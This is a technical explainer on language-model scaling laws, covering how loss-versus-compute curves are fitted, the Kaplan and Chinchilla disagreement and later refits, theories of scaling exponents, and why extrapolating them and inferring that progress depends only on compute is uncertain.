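# Scaling laws as extrapolations, and how far more efficient algorithms can overturn them

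## What a scaling law claims

A scaling law is a formula that machine learning researchers fit to the results of past training runs. For language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar products, it relates how well a model predicts text to the model's size, the amount of text it trained on and the amount of computation used in training. Larger runs give better predictions, and over a wide range the improvement is regular enough that AI companies plan their largest runs around it. The formulas assume a fixed training method, but researchers keep changing the method. Scaling laws therefore don't by themselves support an argument often based on them, that AI progress will continue while computing power grows and stop when that growth stops.

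### Tokens, parameters and training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its training text, web pages that Reddit users had linked to, averaged 1.4 tokens per word.

Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The models in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that encode tokens and their positions.

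Pretraining sets a model's parameters, which start at random values. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the procedure step by step. The model assigns probabilities to the successive tokens of a real text. The training program then computes a loss, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that came next. Finally, the program works backwards through the model and adjusts each parameter slightly to make the text more likely. After many billions of tokens, the result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant.

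Developers turn it into one by further training, called post-training. They train it on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever led to success. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says roughly that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model use it. The scaling laws that made the subject famous describe only pretraining.

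### The loss on one sentence

Take the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon" and suppose that each word is one token. The probabilities below are invented.

| Text so far | Next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | ferry | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| The ferry | leaves | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| The ferry leaves | at | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The ferry leaves at | noon | 0.10 | 2.30 |

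The average of the last column, 3.11, is the pretraining loss on this sentence. Most of it comes from "ferry", since almost any noun can follow "The". Researchers also call this average the cross-entropy loss or the log-perplexity, and measure it in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 22. A model that gave equal probability to 22 tokens at every step, including the correct one, would have about the same loss. If a better model doubled all four probabilities, the loss would drop by 0.69, to 2.41, and the perplexity would halve.

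Greene explains that with logarithms to base 2, the same sum is also the number of bits needed to store the text for a reader who has the same model. The four predicted words take about 18 bits this way, compared with 168 bits for the words and their spaces at one byte per character. A model that predicts text better therefore also compresses it better. Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, relies on this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argues that progress in training better compressors is key to understanding the advance of AI as a whole.

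Developers average the loss over a large body of text kept out of the training data, so that a model cannot score well by memorizing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes OpenAI's test set as a fixed collection of the company's internal code. A loss figure means little unless the reader knows which text and tokenizer were used. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions, which raises the loss per token even though the model is no worse. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) raises this problem with comparing the perplexities of different companies' models.

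The loss cannot fall to zero, because natural language is partly unpredictable. However long a model trains, "The ferry leaves at" may be followed by "noon" or by "six". Kaplan and colleagues concluded for this reason that the trends they found must level off at some point.

### Training compute

Training compute is the arithmetic done in training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. A simple approximation covers most of it. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backwards to find the adjustments costs about twice as much again, or four more. That gives

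training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

or 6ND for short. Kaplan and colleagues, who derive it this way, leave out a term for relating each token to the earlier ones in the text, which is small as long as the model is wide and the stretch of text it takes in at once is short.

Chinchilla, a model from 2022, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Six times 70 billion times 1.4 trillion is about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need nearly nineteen years for that, so developers spread such runs over thousands of processors.

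The approximation counts arithmetic operations, not how well a developer used them. Two runs with identical parameter and token counts can end at different losses if one has cleaner data or a better optimizer, the procedure that sets how far to move each parameter. In this report, "training recipe" means everything about a run except its amount of compute. A scaling law holds for the recipe that produced its data points.

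### A straight line on logarithmic axes

Most scaling laws are power laws, as the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (2025) reports. In its simplest form, a power law for compute reads

L = k × C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C the training compute, k a constant and α the scaling exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides turns it into log L = log k − α log C, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. On a plot whose axes are both logarithmic, so that equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the training runs line up along it.

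Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.050 for compute, provided that model size and data grow in the right proportion. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Their formula gives a loss of 2.66 nats for one petaflop-day (one day of running the machine imagined above), 2.37 for ten petaflop-days and 2.11 for a hundred. Each step cuts the remaining loss by 11 percent and takes ten times as much compute as the one before. Halving the loss at this rate takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times the compute.

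Progress along the line on the plot is steady only while compute grows by a constant factor each year. A developer who adds the same *amount* of compute every year moves along the line more and more slowly. These diminishing returns are part of the law, so seeing them in practice doesn't mean the law has failed.

### From small experiments to large runs

The regularity first appeared in curves of performance against the amount of training data. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu studied how much a larger training set improves a model. They shuffled a large dataset and cut it into portions, each about twice the size of the last, so that the largest was a hundred to a thousand times the size of the smallest. For each portion they searched for the model size that did best, and they scored every model on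 the same held-out data. They did this for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition, using roughly fifty years of processor time.

Hestness and colleagues found power laws in all four domains. They describe a curve with three regions. With very little data, a model can only guess. With more data, its error falls along a straight line on a log-log plot, and it finally levels off at a floor of irreducible error, which their real applications had not yet reached. Earlier theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, but the measured ones lay between about −0.07 and −0.35, with language closest to zero. For models that predict whole words, the exponent was about −0.066, so doubling the data cut the loss by a little over 4 percent. An exponent of −0.5 would have cut it by 29 percent.

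They also varied the models. Two quite different architectures for word prediction gave nearly the same slope. When they replaced the optimizer in a model that predicts single characters, the whole curve dropped by about 5 percent and the slope barely moved. Because the curve is so shallow, getting the same improvement from data alone would take about 1.7 times as much data. Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had yet to find anything that changed the exponent, but they had tried only a handful of changes, on models that were small even by the standards of a few years later, so their result doesn't prove that nothing can.

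They saw the practical use at once. If different designs keep their relative positions as the data grows, a researcher can compare them on small datasets, and a company can project how much computation a target accuracy will need before it buys the machines. Kaplan and colleagues extended the approach to model size and compute, which raised the question of how large to make a model, and how much text to train it on, with a fixed amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla. In one of their methods, they trained models of 70 million to over 10 billion parameters for varying lengths of time, found the model with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute, and fitted power laws to those models.

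By 2023, OpenAI was using the method in its main project, GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that tuning a run of that size by trial and error is impractical, so developers have to rely on small runs. OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of models trained by the same methods with as little as a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the large run began, and without using any of its partial results, OpenAI predicted its final loss with high accuracy.

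Scaling laws are impressive, but they rest much more on experience than on theory. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues conceded that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) still found no existing theory that predicted the exponents for any modern language model. It proposes a theory for the case where data is the limit, and that theory matches experiments on two text collections.

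### Three claims that travel together

People who appeal to "the scaling laws" may have any of these in mind:

- Pretraining loss falls predictably as training compute grows.
- Capability follows loss, so that a model with lower loss can do more of what people want from it.
- Progress in AI therefore requires more compute.

Only the claim about loss is a scaling law in the strict sense. The evidence for it is good within the range of the experiments, when larger runs use the same training recipe as smaller ones.

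Kaplan and colleagues left open whether capability follows loss, which is a separate empirical question. They warned that a smooth improvement in the loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that with scale some individual tasks improve, others plateau and a few get worse. Raschka stresses that log-perplexity measures prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it tracks the perceived quality of OpenAI's models. Capability can also rise while the loss stays the same. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 reasoning models whose parameters are public, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. At the same base-model perplexity, later models gained about 6.9 points a year, roughly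 half the pace of the best open models overall. These results suggest that capability depends on both the loss and what developers do after pretraining.

The claim that progress requires compute is the weakest inference of the three. A scaling law predicts that more compute, with the recipe unchanged, will lower the loss, but it doesn't follow that nothing else will. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, a 5 percent cut in the loss takes about 2.8 times the compute, so a new recipe that achieves the same cut with no extra compute saves the developer that increase. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, the second International AI Safety Report attributes recent advances to better algorithms and better data as well as growth in compute. These three factors may depend on one another. If researchers need ever larger experiments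 to find better recipes, or if the recipes help only in large runs, then progress still requires compute, but for reasons that no loss curve describes.

A better algorithm could upset these three claims in different ways. It could shift the curve, so that reaching any given loss takes less compute than before. It could make the curve steeper, so that the reduction in compute grows with the size of the run. Or it could raise capability in a way that pretraining loss does not measure, in which case the curve would still predict loss accurately but would no longer predict what people care about.

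## How the curves are fitted

A scaling law's predictions are only as accurate as its constants, which researchers estimate from at most a few hundred training runs. Some of these estimates have been wrong. From 2020 to 2022, developers sized their largest models using a rule that depended heavily on how researchers had counted parameters and set up their smallest runs. New experiments corrected the rule, but another team later found mistakes in how the corrected version had been fitted.

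### From training runs to a curve

Researchers first train models of different sizes on different amounts of text, using the same training recipe. For each run, they record the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the loss L that the model reaches.

The next step is to find the lowest loss at each level of compute. Because training compute is about 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. The loss is lowest at a split between these extremes, which researchers call compute-optimal.

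In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues also used a second method, which directly finds the model size that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. They chose nine levels of compute, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each level they trained models of many sizes, adjusting the amount of training text so that every run used the same amount of compute. The losses at each level form a valley when plotted against model size. They fitted a parabola to each valley and read off the model size at the bottom.

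The bottoms of the valleys give two curves, one for the lowest loss and one for the best model size at each level of compute. To extend either curve to larger budgets, researchers choose a formula and use a program to find the constants that best fit the measured points. The choice of formula is a judgment, and the two most influential papers on the subject use different formulas.

### The power laws of 2020

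Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate power law to each resource, in each case with the other resources plentiful. They found an exponent of 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for tokens, beside the 0.050 for compute. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and doubling the text multiplies it by 0.94. They also recommended a split:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27,

where C is the training compute and ∝ means "grows in proportion to". With ten times the compute, a developer who follows this rule makes the model 5.4 times larger and trains it on only 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. The field took the advice. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. A later model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion.

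These power laws have no loss floor, and Kaplan and colleagues noticed that this leads to a contradiction. Under the recommended split of compute, the amount of text grows so slowly that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that the two laws cross at about 10⁴ petaflop-days (8.6 × 10²³ FLOP), a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. The laws had to fail at or before that point. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that 1.7 nats might be a rough estimate of how unpredictable the text is.

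### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann and colleagues built the floor into the formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the loss floor, which even an ideal predictor of the text would incur. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from its limited training data. The sum of these last two terms is the reducible loss.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fitted this formula to more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The fitting program starts from many guesses at the five constants, adjusts each guess to shrink the gap between predicted and measured loss on a logarithmic scale, and keeps the best result. It measures the gap with a Huber loss, which penalizes large misses less than squaring would, so that a few odd runs don't pull the curve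 toward them.

Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. That is a reasonable interpretation, but nobody has measured E. It is the loss the formula approaches as N and D go to infinity, and the fitting program sets it to the value that makes the curve fit best in the range where there are data. E also depends on the text and the tokenizer. An error in E causes errors in the other constants, because a higher E leaves less reducible loss, which then has to fall faster to match the same measurements.

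### Deriving the compute-optimal split

Given the formula, the best split is a short piece of calculus. With the compute C fixed, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N), so the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A/N^a + B × (6N/C)^b.

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying by N gives

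a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b.

At the best split, then, one percent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as one percent more text. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b)),

where G is the constant (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)). If a and b are equal, both powers are one half, and a developer with a hundred times the compute should make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much text. If b is smaller than a, as in the constants above, the amount of text should grow somewhat faster than the model.

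Putting these values back into the formula shows how the loss depends on compute. N^a and D^b both grow as C to the power ab/(a+b), so the two terms of the reducible loss shrink together:

L − E = K × C^(−α), with α = ab/(a+b),

as Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, show in their appendix. This is the straight line on logarithmic axes again, except that the vertical axis now has to show the loss minus the floor. For a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, α comes to 0.154. It is always smaller than both a and b, because the compute has to pay for more parameters and more text at once.

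Hoffmann and colleagues had expected a and b to be closer to one half, based on simple theoretical models. They wrote that future models and training methods should aim to raise these exponents, which would make the curve steeper. If both reached one half, α would be 0.25.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

The new rule implied that the largest models of the day were far too big for the compute spent on them. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, using 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues used three fitting methods, which put the optimal size for that compute between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They trained Chinchilla, a model at the upper end of that range, and compared it with Gopher.

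| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1 | 20 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. It also took less compute to run, because the compute needed to process a token grows with the number of parameters. Its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was 7.16, compared with Gopher's 7.75, but Hoffmann and colleagues advise caution about this result because a model trained on more text is more likely to have been trained on the test passages.

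The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the split, because Chinchilla also had a newer optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mixture of text. In smaller experiments, the new optimizer alone lowered the loss. But a better-controlled trial supported the same conclusion. At 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model with 4.74 billion parameters, about the size that Kaplan's rule recommended, and one with 2.80 billion, close to their own recommendation. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

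Developers could have made this improvement in 2020 without any new invention, by dividing the same compute differently. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that it reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten over much of the range developers have used.

### Why the two papers disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the optimal model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated roughly C^0.50. This gap is evidence against treating the exponents as facts about language.

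Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models, planned for about 130 billion tokens. Runs that stopped early therefore ended before the learning rate was low, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and found that it accounts for little of the gap. They first rebuilt Kaplan's experiment with 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and then removed its suspected flaws one at a time. Over 900 runs went into the analysis. On one of their two text collections the results were:

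| Setup | Power of C at which the best size grows | Best tokens per parameter, across compute levels |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Also counting the output layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shortening the warmup | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Constant learning rate, with optimizer settings tuned for each size | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

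(The starting value is above 0.73 because Kaplan's unadjusted data gave 0.88. The published figure includes a correction for batch size, the number of tokens a model processes between updates.)

Kaplan and colleagues left out the compute used by the output layer, which turns a model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This hardly matters in a large model, but in the smallest models of the experiment it meant missing roughly 90 percent of the compute. They also raised the learning rate from zero over about the first 1.6 billion tokens of every run, a period called the warmup. This was longer than some of the small models should have trained in total, so those models needed extra text just to finish the warmup. Larger compute budgets then needed little more text than the small ones had already used, so it seemed that nearly all the additional compute should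 go into making the model larger.

Pearce and Song reached much the same conclusion with hardly any training. They used the formula with a floor to calculate the losses for models of the sizes Kaplan had used, and counted parameters in Kaplan's way, leaving out those that encode tokens and positions. When they fitted a power law to these calculated losses, the best size grew as C to the power 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models, none above 5 million parameters, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they used Kaplan's count. They didn't notice the problem with the warmup. Porian and colleagues point out that this is probably why Pearce and Song got close to the adjusted 0.73 and not the original 0.88.

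The missing floor also explains much of the difference in the exponent for compute. If the reducible loss follows a power law with exponent α, the slope of the total loss L on logarithmic axes is only α × (L − E)/L, where E is the floor. A later refit of the Chinchilla data gives an α of 0.178 and a floor of 1.82. With these values, the slope is 0.07 at a loss of 3, which is typical of small models. Pearce and Song obtained about the same slope by fitting a law without a floor to their artificial data, and it is not far from Kaplan's unadjusted 0.057. At a loss of 1.97, the slope falls to 0.014. A straight line fitted to small models therefore matches them well but predicts far too much improvement for large ones.

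Porian and colleagues found that fixing the warmup and fixing the optimizer settings each lowered the loss of their smallest runs by up to half a nat per token, but barely changed the loss of their largest. Poorly tuned small models can therefore change the slope of a fitted scaling law as well as add noise to it. A report that a new recipe has a steeper curve than an old one is convincing only if it shows that both were tuned equally carefully at small scale.

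### The refit of 2024

Two of the Chinchilla paper's fitting methods supported about 20 tokens per parameter, but the formula it published implied about 70 at Chinchilla's scale. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the formula. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and set aside five outliers, whose models were trained on very little text for their size.

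| | E | A | B | a | b | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| Refit | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 |

Two mistakes account for the difference. The published paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28. Because b is an exponent on numbers like 10¹¹, the rounding inflates the text term by about 13 percent. The fitting program had also stopped before reaching the best constants. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the values small enough to trigger the program's stopping rule. The team confirmed this. The early stop also explains why they had reported an implausibly narrow margin of error on the split. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a margin so narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

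The refit gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Its constants also indicate that Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. With these constants, Gopher's predicted loss is 2.00, of which 0.05 comes from limited size and 0.13 from limited text. Chinchilla's is 1.97, with 0.08 from each. Gopher's extra parameters helped very little, because the shortage of text added more than twice as much to its loss as limited size did.

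So the recommended split of compute held up, although the floor and the exponent for compute both changed. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) perturbed the original method and results in various ways and again confirmed the split. The split is still uncertain at larger scales, since Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

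### What it takes to halve the reducible loss

The exponent determines how much more compute a given improvement needs. If the reducible loss follows C^(−α), where C is compute, halving it requires multiplying the compute by 2^(1/α).

| Source of the exponent | α | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.154 | about 90 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refit | 0.178 | about 50 times |
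| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | about 1,700 times |

Under the refit of Chinchilla's scaling law, the model's loss is about 1.97, of which about 0.16 is reducible. Halving the reducible part takes about 50 times Chinchilla's compute, or roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This lowers the total loss by 4 percent, to 1.90, and the perplexity from 7.2 to 6.7.

The three estimates in the table are of different quantities, because half of the reducible loss on one test set is a different target from half of it on another. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of under 30 million parameters, used different text and a different tokenizer from Hoffmann's, and subtracted a floor of 1.9. When the tokenizer is the same and the text is similar, their exponent agrees well with the results of Porian and colleagues, which Gundlach and colleagues give as 0.092 to 0.106.

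Even the first two rows, which rest on the same experiments, are easy to misread if only their exponents are compared. The original fit has a smaller exponent than the refit, but it also has a lower floor, which leaves more loss to remove. Lowering Chinchilla's loss by 0.08 takes about 50 times the compute according to the refit and only about 15 times according to the original constants. An exponent is therefore of little use for estimating compute without its floor. A comparison between two recipes is informative when the same team measures both on the same text, with the same tokenizer and the same floor.

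### Fitting in 2026

The formula with a floor is still the standard one. *Skaling* (2026), a paper from Meta by Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, is a good example of current practice. They used two grids of training runs, one of 404 from another team and one of 134 that they trained themselves. For each of their own runs, they set the learning rate and batch size by a published rule based on the model's size and the amount of training text, which guards against the badly tuned small models that had misled Kaplan. They kept the largest runs out of the fit and used them to check its predictions.

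In the standard formula, size and text make separate contributions to the loss, so the benefit of more text is the same for a small model as for a large one. Videau and colleagues found that this is slightly wrong. Increasing both together helps more than the separate terms allow. They added one constant, k:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k.

With k = 1, this is the standard formula. Any other k links the two terms, as a formula in Kaplan's paper did. On their own grid, the new formula cut the average error on three held-out runs from 5.2 to 0.7 percent of the loss. Those runs used larger models and more text than any in the fit. On the other team's grid, the error on such runs fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent, though the improvement was clear on runs that were larger in only one respect. Even an error of 2 percent matters, because for a model like Chinchilla, 2 percent of the total loss is a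 quarter of the reducible part.

Changing the formula also changes the calculated best ratio of training tokens to parameters, by a factor of a hundred at the compute levels of the largest current models. Videau and colleagues report that their formula follows the measured trend more closely. They write that the leading laboratories mostly avoid the problem by fixing this ratio and fitting a simple curve of loss against compute.

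The constants remain uncertain even when everyone agrees on the formula. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) applied the standard fitting procedure to four published sets of runs, then looked for other constants that fit each set at least as well. It extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Curves fitted to the same set of runs differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they implied for the same loss. Part of this spread arises because the standard procedure often stops short of the best fit, but a better search doesn't always remove it. On an artificial dataset, the paper found two curves that were both within 1 percent of the best possible fit and still disagreed by a factor of 75.

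## Why extending a curve is an extrapolation

Developers rely on scaling laws most at scales where nobody has measured them. They fit a curve to small training runs and use it to plan a run that uses a thousand or ten thousand times as much compute. Some of these forecasts have been very accurate, but they all depend on assumptions that small runs can't fully test. One of these assumptions, that there will be enough new text to train on, is already doubtful.

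### What has to stay the same

The forecast assumes that one formula holds at both scales. A good fit shows only that the formula describes the runs behind it.

Extending a curve also assumes that the large run uses the same training recipe as the small runs. A developer who switches optimizers for the large run moves to a different curve and has no measured points on it.

Extending the curve also assumes that the quality of the data stays the same. Under the compute-optimal split, a thousand times the compute requires about 32 times as much text. A small run can use the best few percent of a collection, but the large run may need all of it, including the lower-quality text.

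Finally, the developer has to tune the small and large models equally well. They can try hundreds of settings on a small model but may get only one attempt at the large one. Poorly tuned small models, like Kaplan's, make the forecast too optimistic. If only the large model is poorly tuned, it will perform worse than an otherwise correct forecast.

### Theories of the exponent

A theory that predicted the constants would make these forecasts much safer. One candidate starts from the geometry of the data. A photograph consists of millions of numbers, but photographs of one face differ in only a few ways, such as angle and lighting. The possible inputs therefore lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network in effect fits a function on this surface, and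 that the surface's number of dimensions, d, sets the scaling exponent.

In this argument, the network divides the d-dimensional surface into small regions and makes a simple prediction in each. Halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many regions and parameters. If each prediction is a straight-line approximation, its error shrinks as the square of the width. The loss shrinks as the square of the error, and so as the fourth power of the width, which gives an exponent of about 4/d for loss against parameter count.

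In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the argument to the amount of data and tested it. When they generated artificial data with a chosen d, the exponents closely matched 4/d. On standard image collections, the relationship was "less clear". Adding noise to the images changed the exponent strongly, but merging the categories into broader ones did not. For language, the theory implies about 53 dimensions if we use Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for parameters, 0.076, but only about 12 if we use Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34. Much of this difference comes from whether the fitted formula has a loss floor.

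*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) instead assumes that a model learns separate skills and facts, each of which it either has or lacks. Suppose the k-th most common skill helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A model that has learned the n most common skills still incurs extra loss on predictions that need the rarer ones, and their shares add up to an amount proportional to n^(−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the exponent for parameters is α.

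For data, they assume that a model needs some minimum number of examples, τ, to learn a skill. With D examples in total, n then grows as (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), so the exponent for data is α/(α+1), which is always smaller than the exponent for parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues' published values, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, roughly fit that pattern. But Kaplan and colleagues found 0.076 and 0.095, and the refit of the Chinchilla data gives 0.348 and 0.366, so in both cases the exponent for data is larger, contrary to the prediction. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the skills model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

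Michaud and colleagues also looked for the skills in Pythia, a family of real models trained on the same text. They measured seven sizes, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The six smallest gave an exponent of 0.083. The largest did not fit the curve, and they left it out of the estimate. They then sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions into groups that seemed to use the same skill. According to the theory, the group sizes should have fallen with a slope of −1.08 on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so it is compatible with this theory but also with many others.

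Neither theory lets a developer calculate the curve of a new recipe before training anything. Researchers estimate the dimension of the data and the frequencies of the skills from trained networks, and neither theory determines the loss floor or the multiplying constants. In the skills theory, a recipe that needs half as many examples per skill reaches any given loss with half the data, and the slope stays the same. But Bahri and colleagues found that the exponent for image networks rose with the width of the network up to a point, so a model's design can also change the slope. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory covers only the case where data is the limit, so for now developers have to measure the constants of each new recipe.

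### Forecasts that held

The best-known successful extrapolation is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss, which spanned about four orders of magnitude of compute. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor and measured the loss on internal code that was not in the training data. In the published chart, GPT-4's final loss falls on the predicted curve.

This is strong evidence that such forecasts can work, but weaker evidence that they usually do. OpenAI gave no figure for the error and disclosed neither the model's size nor its compute, so nobody outside can check the result. A company whose forecast fails also has little reason to publish it. And a large part of the project went into training methods that behave predictably as models grow, so the result doesn't show that the assumptions of extrapolation hold without that work.

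Hoffmann and colleagues' successful forecast that a smaller model would beat Gopher covered a shorter distance, about 190 times beyond the largest of their nine compute levels. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reports accurate extrapolation of task performance to scales more than 100,000 times larger than those in the fitted data. However, the tests used existing results, which is easier than forecasting a run that nobody has done.

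### Bends in the curve

Caballero and colleagues' main point is that many scaling curves consist of several straight stretches with bends between them. For one bend, their formula is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f),

where y is the measure of performance and x the quantity that grows. The bend lies at x = d, and a smaller f makes it sharper. Ignoring the floor a, the slope is −c₀ well before the bend and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it.

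The formula with bends extrapolated better than four simpler formulas on 69 percent of image tasks and 75 percent of language tasks. Its advantage was small for pretraining loss. On five sets of language-model losses, it missed the held-out points by 0.04 to 0.10 percent, while an ordinary power law with a floor missed them by 0.03 to 0.17 percent. Leaving out the floor gave much larger errors of 0.6 to 1.7 percent. Bends are therefore mainly a problem for forecasts of what models can do.

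If a curve bends sharply, any forecast based only on points before the bend can fail. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of 144 to 1,008 examples and averaging over more than a thousand runs at each size. The error began to fall much faster at around 415 examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if they included runs with at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed runs with 415, so repeating the smaller experiments more times would not have helped.

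Loss curves can bend too. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which compares optimizers, fits loss against compute with the sum of two power laws and a constant floor. The steeper power law shrinks faster as compute grows, so the curve gets shallower, and a single power law fitted to the small runs would predict too low a loss for large ones.

### An uncertain floor

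The loss floor is hard to estimate because no run gets close to it. For example, two invented curves could be L = 1.80 + 1.20 × C^(−0.15) and L = 1.50 + 1.49 × C^(−0.11), where C is compute in arbitrary units. Their losses differ by at most 0.01 between C = 1 and C = 100, but their floors are 1.80 and 1.50.

| Compute | Loss with a floor of 1.80 | Loss with a floor of 1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
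| 10 | 2.65 | 2.66 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| 100,000 | 2.01 | 1.92 |

A developer with runs from 1 to 100 units of compute could hardly tell these curves apart. At a thousand times more compute, their losses differ by 0.09, and reaching a loss of 1.92 takes nearly 50 times more compute on the curve with the higher floor than on the other.

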